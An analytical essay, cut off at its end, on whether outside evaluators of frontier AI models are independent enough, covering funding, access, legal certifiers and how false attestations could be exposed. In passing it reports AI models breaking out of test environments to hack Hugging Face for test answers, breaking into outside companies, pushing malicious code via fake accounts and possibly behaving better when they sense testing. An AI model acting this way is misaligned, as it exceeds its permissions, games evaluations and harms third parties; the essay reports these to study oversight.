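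Some of these outsiders receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of charities, companies and government bodies, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. This isn't necessarily a sign of wrongdoing, since few charities fund AI safety and those that do tend to support several evaluators. But if three evaluators agree and all three depend on the same foundation to survive, readers should count them as somewhat fewer than three independent opinions.

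The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the real share of developer money could be higher. It also depends on what developers chose to cite, and a simple count gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a month's work. Most importantly, the map can't show whether the money changed any results. Drexler and Polacek could compare private ratings with later defaults, but nobody has a similar record for AI evaluators.

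### Donations, fees and public money

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In what seems to be an older fundraising post, it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because many of these employees presumably own shares in the companies METR examines.

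Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, thinks evaluators should charge. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

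These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular verdict, but it can still hire a different evaluator next time, which was the main threat to Arthur Andersen's partners at Enron. However, charging fees also gives an evaluator future income to lose if readers stop believing it, as Klein and Leffler's argument implies. How well this works for Apollo depends on how many clients it has and how large the biggest one is.

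In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN accepts that a business paid by those it assesses will always look less impartial. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says it is "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator. Shea Brown of the AI assurance firm BABL AI says clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work, so large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known ones. Reputation therefore already matters in this market, but clients are the ones judging it, and in Frenkel's model they may value an evaluator for being lenient.

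Accenture's work for Anthropic is the clearest case of issuer-pays among evaluators of the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team that works inside Anthropic, attacks its models to find weaknesses and tests their safeguards. Anthropic pays for this directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That covers building capacity, so Accenture's fee could be much smaller.

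Accenture is Anthropic's customer and business partner as well as its evaluator. Stanciuc notes that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which is similar to a joint venture, according to Plushcap's (2025) summary of Anthropic's blog.

In one way this makes Accenture more independent, because Anthropic would hesitate to upset such a large customer. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and it would be awkward to publish a finding that Claude is unsafe while promoting Claude-based systems to clients. That problem would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation. The arrangement also risks repeating what happened in Andersen's Houston office. Anthropic is presumably a small client for Accenture as a whole, but it may be a very large one for Faculty,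 whose staff will do the testing and write the conclusions.

Payment does less harm when readers know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December, around the time OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. Epoch later said it had not been free to reveal the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

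The score may have been honest. But readers in November had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the questions, and mathematicians who would have refused to help OpenAI had no chance to refuse. Epoch also risked its reputation by agreeing to keep quiet to suit OpenAI's schedule.

Epoch AI's *support us* page now lists its paid work by client and year, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. The list shows that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark and for two jobs in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, and METR paid Epoch in 2025 to help build a software engineering benchmark. A list like this at least lets readers decide which results to treat with caution.

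Taxpayers fund government institutes, so an unhappy developer can't cut their budgets. An institute may have other reasons to be lenient, for example if ministers hope the developer will open an office in the country. Unless a law lets it demand access, it also has to ask developers for access to their models, as a charity does.

### What a developer can withhold without paying anything

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs developers to give it access to their models. Suppose it works with four developers of equal importance, which is roughly METR's position in its May report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If it refuses to give a false attestation and the developer shuts it out, it loses a quarter of its access. Under the rule s ≤ q, an evaluator that cares only about access is better off being honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 25%. That is a demanding standard,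 given that the SEC charged the auditor in only 17% of known cases of misreporting.

Refusing fees does help an evaluator stay honest. Suppose it works with four developers, values donations as much as access, and keeps its donors when a developer leaves. Losing one developer then takes away only an eighth of what it values, so honesty is the better choice whenever the probability of exposure is above 12.5%. A commercial evaluator with the same four clients would lose a quarter of both its fees and its access, so for it the probability must still be above 25%.

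The true threshold may be lower, because a developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny would look bad if it expelled its evaluator after a critical report. But it could limit access less openly by answering questions slowly, offering an older version of the model or turning down individual requests, much as Enron could have quietly withheld a consulting contract. Other developers may also become more guarded after reading a harsh report about a competitor, in which case an evaluator that offended one developer would lose more than a quarter of its access.

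The quality of access also varies. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even honest investigators can miss something important when their access is this limited.

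Developers give METR large amounts of free usage, and METR acknowledges that several let it use their models for research even when it isn't evaluating them. A developer could therefore disrupt METR's other work by ending this arrangement. METR could buy the usage instead, but it would have to raise the money from donors.

Evaluators and developers also compete for staff. METR needs people who understand the newest safety research, which it says means hiring people who might otherwise work for developers, where pay keeps rising. Evaluators who might later work for a developer have a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody offers a bribe. For example, suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could earn $800,000 at the company under review. If a harsh report lowers the chance of being hired there from 20% to 10%, it reduces the evaluator's expected pay by $60,000 a year. As at Andersen,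 the person who decided to soften the report would bear only a small part of any damage to their organisation's reputation.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds many gaps in the conditions. They cover current employment by the developer but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. They are also lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and they allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

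Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator called Andy, whose sister owns shares in the developer and whose father invested in it and funds the evaluation. Halfway through, the developer offers Andy a job at four times his salary. Andy also worries that he won't be invited back if his report isn't glowing.

Most of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. For example, a standard could require evaluators to disclose job offers, or bar them from joining a developer for a year after assessing it. Bak-Coleman thinks the conditions can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. Any code of conduct for evaluators would probably have the same problem, because the developer controls the access and hasn't signed the code.

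### Is METR independent enough of Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. The essay appeared shortly after Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies and compared this arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks.

The objection Gyges considers most serious concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same under accountants' rules, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

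Gyges also objects to METR's funding. The free usage METR accepts would be worth many millions of dollars if sold, although Gyges is sure METR would never sell it. Gyges then traces some of METR's funding indirectly to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR mostly no longer takes money from Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

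Gyges also doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, because METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The essay's other objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

METR's reply, in effect, is its policy on conflicts of interest. METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority, and promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It has done so at least some of the time. The November assessment disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and Gyges's best evidence about social ties came from METR's own disclosure. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and readers can't easily tell how much to discount a report because its writer has friends at the company.

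Anthropic has also published criteria for its evaluators. They need expertise, and to count as independent they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the equity criterion and, apart from its free usage, largely meets the financial one. Operational dependence is harder to rule out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees at Anthropic use equipment and workspace the company provides, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Those six are about a sixth of METR's staff. Accenture clearly struggles to meet the financial criterion, since Anthropic pays it. If Anthropic applied its criteria strictly, it might have no embedded evaluators left.

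Gyges's weakest objection is the trail of donations. For it to bias a report, investors in Anthropic would have to care about METR's findings, and METR would have to expect their displeasure to reach it through two other organisations. METR also has many other donors. The point about size is correct but has little to do with capture, because an understaffed evaluator can still be honest about the small part of a company it has examined.

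The point about friends is stronger, though it's not obvious which way such ties would bias an evaluator. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. People close to the movement may be quicker than most to see danger in AI, which would make their reports harsher. They may also trust Anthropic more than its competitors. A reader could look for this second bias by comparing how METR treats different companies, but METR tries not to invite such comparisons.

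METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is the best evidence against Gyges's flat no. But the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement still stands, and METR can't change that by behaving well. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on access in advance, and that developers give a specific reason whenever they deny a request. They also point out that the law already provides for on-site inspections in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

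### When the law requires a certifier

A legal requirement makes scrutiny harder for developers to avoid, but it may still let them choose who does it. The main American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers against safety outcomes the government sets. Illinois has taken a simpler route with SB 315, which, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, makes large developers "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law. A company normally chooses and pays the auditors it retains.

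The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes the other three schemes in the table and notes that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers in each.

| Law or bill | What it does | Who selects the certifier | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit | The developer | The developer |
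| FRONTIER Act (introduced in Congress in July 2026) | Would require the largest developers to retain IVOs, which would report to federal overseers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer |
| Connecticut's pilot | Offers companies a voluntary certificate that would help them in court | The company, from up to five IVOs approved by the state | The company |
| California SB 813 (failed in 2026) | Would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits over harm | The developer, from bodies accredited by the attorney general | The developer |

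Under the Illinois audit requirement, a developer that dismisses its auditor has to find another. This protects auditors as a group and answers Gyges's objection that Anthropic could end outside oversight. But an individual auditor can still lose the client to someone more lenient, which is the threat that matters most to the people writing the audit report.

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers choose and pay IVOs, which gives IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. The essay favors mandatory liability insurance instead, because it puts an insurer's own money at risk.

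Supporters of IVOs reply that licensing and competition will keep certifiers honest. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold accountable for results. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, developed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that meet a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Governments would authorise several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and includes safeguards meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

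Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it argues that separate organisations should build a system, test it and set the standard. It criticises an OpenAI plan because developers would hire their own auditor instead of using government-licensed evaluators subject to rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom's own critics object to it on roughly the same grounds. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

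A licence could strengthen an IVO's incentives considerably. ChuoAoyama kept most of its clients after its scandal, but an IVO that lost its licence would lose all of its certification business, so L would be close to 1. But the state can only punish misconduct it discovers. Gujarat's pollution auditors could lose their certification for a false report, yet false readings were common, and the SEC's recognition of rating agencies did not prevent their failures before 2008. Someone therefore needs to check the certifiers' work, and the value of the IVO proposals depends heavily on who would do that and how often.

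A more basic problem with the argument from competition is that there are so few customers. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. If one IVO certified all six and earned the same amount from each, each company would provide about 17% of its business. If three IVOs split the companies equally, each developer would provide half of its certifier's business, so honesty would be profitable only if dishonesty had at least a 50% chance of being exposed. With six IVOs, each would depend on a single client. Competition would also give a dissatisfied developer somewhere else to go, as Fitch's growth did for bond issuers.

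Ball argues for competition mostly as a way to find better methods of governing a new technology, and several bodies trying different methods will probably learn more than one would. But what they learn is useful only if developers choose the body with the best methods, and a developer may prefer the cheapest or least demanding one.

Fathom seems to recognise part of this problem. It wants certification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, and it concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary certification more naturally. Many companies sell products built on AI, so a voluntary market could also have far more than six customers. Losing one of them would then matter much less to an IVO.

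The legal benefit of certification also affects whether a developer has reason to choose a good certifier. Under California's bill, a certificate would have been valuable even if nobody believed it, because it would have shielded the developer from lawsuits, much as a triple-A rating reduced the capital a bank had to hold. Connecticut's certificate helps a company in court but doesn't shield it completely. A judge could presumably still ask how carefully the IVO had done its work, which gives the company some reason to choose a good one.

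The dispute is about who selects the certifier, and a law can settle that separately from who pays. A state could bill developers and still decide which licensed IVO examines each of them.

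## Would a wrong AI attestation be found out?

An evaluator that depends equally on four developers has a selfish reason to stay honest only if a false attestation has at least a 25% chance of exposure. Nobody has measured this chance, q, for AI evaluators, but it can be broken into three steps: something has to go wrong, the public has to hear about it, and readers have to blame the evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator puts a model's chance of a serious failure at 1% a year when the true figure is 3%, and the developer withdraws the model after a year. If the public has a 50% chance of hearing about a failure, and readers then have a 50% chance of blaming the evaluator, q is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75%. Now suppose the evaluator says that a model can't do a certain job when it can. If there is a 60% chance that users get the model to do the job, a 90% chance that the public then hears about it,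 and an 80% chance that readers then blame the evaluator, q is about 43%. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to raise the first result to 25%.

### Why "low risk" is hard to disprove

A single failure doesn't disprove a verdict of "low risk". It is also hard to think of an event that would disprove METR's November judgement that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

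Verdicts also go out of date quickly, which leaves little time to test them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 in under a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change a model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. That would make audits more accurate, but if a verdict had lapsed before a failure, the evaluator could truthfully say that it no longer applied.

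When something goes wrong, the developer tends to get most of the blame because it built the model. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (August 2026), Freedman and Hadfield wrote about OpenAI and Anthropic models that had broken into other organisations' systems. They criticised the companies' power to judge their own safety, and mentioned METR and Apollo Research only as organisations with the expertise to help. Not blaming METR seems fair, since it had warned in May that AI agents might act without permission on a small scale. But the case shows how easily an evaluator can escape blame.

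Evaluators also limit their share of the blame when they explain what they did not examine. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Readers need to know this, but if the reviewers' view that the risk was probably low turned out to be wrong, the reviewers could point out that Anthropic had written everything they relied on.

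Readers can't tell whether an evaluator was careless or unlucky unless they know what it saw and how it reacted, which is usually confidential. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment was ambiguous, so even a critic who later obtained it could struggle to show that METR should have known better.

### How long a record takes to reveal a lax certifier

Suppose the systems that a careful certifier passes fail at a rate of 1% a year, and those that a lax one passes fail at 3%. A failure is then three times as likely if the certifier is lax, so it triples the odds that the certifier is lax. Each year that a system runs without failing multiplies those odds by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

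If the certifier really is lax, an average system-year adds

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

to the natural logarithm of the odds. For a reader who starts with even odds, reaching 20 to 1 means adding ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0132 gives about 230 system-years. Over that time the lax certifier's systems fail 6.9 times on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1,960, while the 223 quiet years divide them by about 95.

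After 230 system-years, a lax certifier still has nearly an even chance, through luck, of a record that falls short of 20 to 1 odds against it. A careful certifier needs about 325 system-years on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If the failure rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, which may be closer to what people mean by a low risk of catastrophe, exposing the lax certifier would take about 2,300 system-years.

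There are far too few frontier models for this. The study of evaluators' funding described earlier covered 75 system cards. If each card described one model, each model stayed in use for a full year, and a single certifier had passed them all, that certifier would have a record of 75 system-years, a third of the number required. A certifier that passed five models a year would need 46 years to reach that number. Models from one developer also share training methods and safeguards, so they may fail together, and ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated systems.

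### What could come out sooner

Readers can judge a certifier without waiting for a catastrophe if they can learn from smaller failures. Suppose 10% of a careful certifier's systems have a minor incident each year, compared with 30% of a lax one's. The same calculation gives about 20 system-years instead of 230. This works only if minor incidents correlate with serious risk and the public hears about them.

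The public's chances of hearing about such failures look mixed. When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to their own test, Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it noticed too. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies, but Anthropic discovered this only months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield, who advocate licensed verifiers, conclude that the public knows about the failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That holds for the Anthropic cases, but it understates the role of victims, since Hugging Face could have spoken up even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

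Even the developer can miss an incident in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, and missed a fourth break-in. That break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then made a larger search that no outsider could have made without its help. It searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

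Anthropic found the fourth break-in in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing to share files with an outside evaluator therefore helped uncover the break-in before METR had read the files. This is a good argument for wide access, though the public still relied on Anthropic to disclose what it found.

A second evaluator can also expose a mistake by testing the same model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both investigated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Repeating a test is a good way to catch a wrong count, but honest evaluators can agree on the counts and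 still disagree about the risk.

Users may show within weeks that an evaluator has underestimated a model's abilities. Short-term forecasts take a little longer to check and need precise wording. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment warned of a substantial risk that Anthropic's progress would accelerate further. Benchmark scores should show within a year or so whether it has. But if it hasn't, that won't make METR wrong, because METR warned only of a risk. Readers could score METR's forecasts much more easily if it gave each one a probability and a date.

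### Being right where people can check

A record on checkable statements builds up much faster than a record on rare disasters. Suppose a careful evaluator gets 90% of its checkable statements right and a careless one gets 60%. The careful one is then about 58 times as likely to get ten in a row right (1.5 to the power of 10). In the earlier example, equally strong evidence would take about 200 system-years without a failure.

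This is good evidence of skill, at least at similar tasks. For the sabotage review discussed below, METR (2026) used its own time-horizon estimates for several Claude models, which other researchers can compare with what the models later do. An evaluator that measures abilities well probably understands the models, which helps it judge their risks. But it may still have no reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding something.

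Checkable statements are much weaker evidence of honesty. An evaluator that is honest only when it expects a lie to be caught would also get all ten right, so we can't use the record to tell it from one that is always honest. The audit firms in Gujarat that worked under both systems showed that this can happen. Anyone who judged those firms by the plants where engineers repeated readings would have trusted them too much at the others.

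The most informative check would test a statement that the evaluator never expected anyone to check, such as an assurance about redacted evidence that later becomes public. METR's November assurances have not yet had such a test because White refused to show the missing material to a parliamentary committee.

### AI attestations that events have tested

Few outside attestations about frontier models have been clearly tested so far. The closest case is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) published in March. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but worried that Anthropic might have failed to detect some misaligned behaviour.

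METR was right to worry about undetected behaviour, because the January break-in had already happened and Anthropic would not find it for another five months. The break-in doesn't show that METR's main conclusion was wrong. Claude had been told in the test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target isn't necessarily trying to sabotage anyone. But METR would surely have wanted to know about the break-in, and its readers had no way of knowing that the evidence was incomplete.

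The same gap affected METR's May report on four developers. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary, counts 44 documented incidents of misalignment in METR's analysis, and the January break-in can't have been one of them. METR concluded that agents could start only small rogue deployments, not robust ones. The Hugging Face attack in July fits that conclusion fairly well, since the models got out but people noticed. The attack is loose confirmation at best, because METR had assessed the agents of February and March, and one of the models in the attack was still in testing in July. Breaking into a website also differs from setting up a group of agents that keeps running in secret.

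METR's objection in May that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was too weak has also held up. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated this risk low in August, but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. The change might be explained equally well by the newer models or by the strength of METR's argument.

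In the clearest reversal, Anthropic revised an earlier rating of itself for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. ai.rud.is reports that the gap had lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. If a company with full access to its own systems can take that long to find a mistake, readers of an outside evaluator's attestation shouldn't expect to find one quickly.

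None of these cases clearly shows that an outside evaluator wrongly passed a frontier model. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few system-years and such a low chance of exposure, the record would probably look the same if one of the evaluators were lax.

### Delve and the leaked security reports

Suspicions can also surface through an anonymous accusation, as happened with a much more ordinary kind of certificate, the SOC 2 report. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security measures, and business customers often demand one before buying software. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain these reports. In 2026 an anonymous author accused it of arranging fake ones.

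DeepDelver, who wrote *Delve* (2026), worked for one of Delve's clients. A few hundred clients had received an email saying that their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and were fraudulent, and staff at several of them compared notes. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, that audit firms signed them with little or no checking, and that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to Analytics Drift, the central allegation is that 493 of 494 reports were 99.8% identical, including the grammatical errors.

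Delve denies the allegations, and much of what is alleged has not been established. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Delve blamed a targeted cyberattack and the misrepresentation of internal data, and said it had never signed an audit report because independent auditors do that. Both sides accept that internal data got out. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed this and cited a breakdown of trust. No regulator had acted by 4 April 2026, according to Analytics Drift. Much of the shared wording could have come from a standard template, which would not prove that the auditors had skipped their work, but identical findings about companies with different systems would be harder to explain.

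By DeepDelver's account, the suspicions became public because of the leak, not because of a security breach at a certified company. Anyone with hundreds of reports could see how similar they were, but a customer who received one had nothing to compare it with. Clients had seen warning signs much earlier. DeepDelver recalls Delve telling its clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. DeepDelver's own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. The clients best placed to expose the reports had a reason to keep quiet, because they needed the reports to win business.

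Employees of AI developers could be in a similar position if they knew that an evaluator had been too generous. Copied paragraphs are unlikely to expose a frontier evaluator, because it writes only a few long reports, each about different models. A leak of earlier drafts or of messages between the evaluator and the developer would be more revealing, because it could show what the evaluator knew when it signed.

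## What can strengthen an attestation while its evidence stays hidden?

If the guesses above are right, an evaluator that falsely calls a model low-risk has less than a 1% chance of being exposed, while a single developer may control a quarter of its access. Several changes can strengthen an attestation without making the evidence public. Someone can check the evaluator's work privately, the developer can have less power over the evaluator, a false attestation can have worse consequences for the evaluator, or the evaluator can ask readers to take less on trust.

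### Checking the work in private

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits, read the confidential files, and judge whether the work supports the audit opinion. The PCAOB then publishes the main failings but not the client's papers.

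Inspection raises the exposure probability q because it can catch false attestations before a disaster reveals them. If inspectors open one file in four and recognise 60% of the false attestations in those files, inspection alone brings q to 15%. Inspectors can also see what the certifier knew when it signed, which helps them tell carelessness from bad luck. Inspectors who had opened Andersen's Enron records in the spring of 2001 might have found the partners' concerns months before Enron collapsed.

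Inspection works less well if the firm knows which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for misconduct that included using stolen information about planned inspections to revise audit files. Clients and investors also learn only part of what inspectors find, because the PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects the problem within a year. The firm loses little business over failings they never hear about.

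Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Law professor Gabriel Weil objects in the AI Frontiers essay that such a body would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to use private certifiers. The objection has some force, but rereading one file in four takes far fewer experts than doing every evaluation. Inspectors would also need a right to see the files, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement could block. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* suggests that professional associations consider writing such access into their members' agreements.

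A second evaluator with the same access examines the model as well as the paperwork, so it can catch mistakes that an inspector would miss. It needs to reach its conclusion before it sees the other evaluator's. Otherwise it may agree with a more famous evaluator, much as certifiers in Mariano's model agree with the public. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI together, as Charnock and colleagues describe, so readers did not get two separate opinions.

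Two evaluators may also both be lenient because they hope to work with the same developer again. A second opinion therefore raises q most when someone other than the developer chooses the second evaluator. Developers will probably resist second opinions, since each extra evaluator means that another group of outsiders knows their secrets.

Random back-checks are cheaper, because they repeat only a sample of the certifier's measurements. They were part of the Gujarat reform that sharply cut false pollution readings. The method suits AI models better than chimneys, because a developer can store the exact version that the evaluator tested. After an evaluator reports, a back-checker could pick twenty of its tests and run them again. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not poor judgement. For example, METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the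 same tests, and repeating those tests wouldn't show which one to believe.

Evaluators could also seal their evidence for later release. Secrets about AI training lose their value quickly, so a developer that would never release a file today might allow its publication in three years. Along with its report, the evaluator would publish a hash of the file, which is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the file since the report.

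An evaluator that expects outsiders to read its notes eventually has a reason to be careful with assurances about redacted evidence that readers can't otherwise check. But the deterrent weakens with delay. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, losing its business in three years costs the evaluator only 73% as much as losing it now, and the people who wrote the report may have left by then. Some files, such as those on weapons, could never be made public. The contract also has to set the release date in advance, because a developer that can refuse later probably will if the file is embarrassing.

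### Reducing the developer's power over the evaluator

When a regulator or a lottery assigns the evaluator, a developer can't reward leniency with the next contract. This lowers the client share s. The best evidence that assignment helps is the Gujarat reform, though that reform also included other changes. Assignment needs a reasonably long list of capable evaluators. With only three on the list, each would soon meet the same developer again, and the lottery might assign a specialist in biological weapons to investigate computer security.

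Fixed terms reduce s only if the developer can't end the appointment early and the evaluator can't hope for renewal. Rotation alone seems to do little. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and most auditors still under-reported pollution. Frequent changes also waste what evaluators have learned about a developer. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know the company's infrastructure. As a partial substitute for rotation, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who don't work inside the developer periodically review the findings of their coworkers who do.

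Another option is to cap the share of income an evaluator can earn from any one client. Brundage and colleagues report that rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. They accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because it has so few companies. An evaluator with four equal developers as clients could meet a 15% cap only if it earned at least 40% of its income elsewhere. As at Andersen, a client's share of the whole firm's income would also be a poor measure of how much the team writing the report depends on that client.

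Under pooled funding, a client doesn't pay its evaluator directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each large developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them.

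One precedent is the association that more than twenty entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler explosion in Germany in 1865. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now test German cars. But AI developers have less reason to want a strict inspector than a brewer who could lose a brewery to a boiler explosion, because much of the harm from an AI system would fall on strangers.

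A pool also makes the evaluator dependent on the fund. An evaluator that gets all its income from one fund has a client share of 100% with that fund, so the fund's managers must have no stake in the verdicts. The developers would still control access, so pooling the fees reduces s no further than refusing fees and relying on donations.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet proposed a related arrangement for bonds, known as platform-pays. The issuer pays a central platform, such as an exchange, and the platform chooses and pays the rating agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned agencies to structured products. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead left the matter to the SEC, which studied the idea but did not adopt it.

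For AI, the platform could be a cloud company that sells several developers' models, or a government purchasing office. Either could refuse to offer a model whose developer obstructed the evaluator, which a fund can't do. But cloud companies are a doubtful choice because they earn money from every model they sell, and some own stakes in developers or build models themselves. A purchasing office has no such interest, but its power depends on how much developers want its business.

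### Making a false attestation cost more

Legal liability can make a certifier lose more than its future clients. If exposure also brings damages equal to a fraction F of the certifier's future profit, honesty pays when

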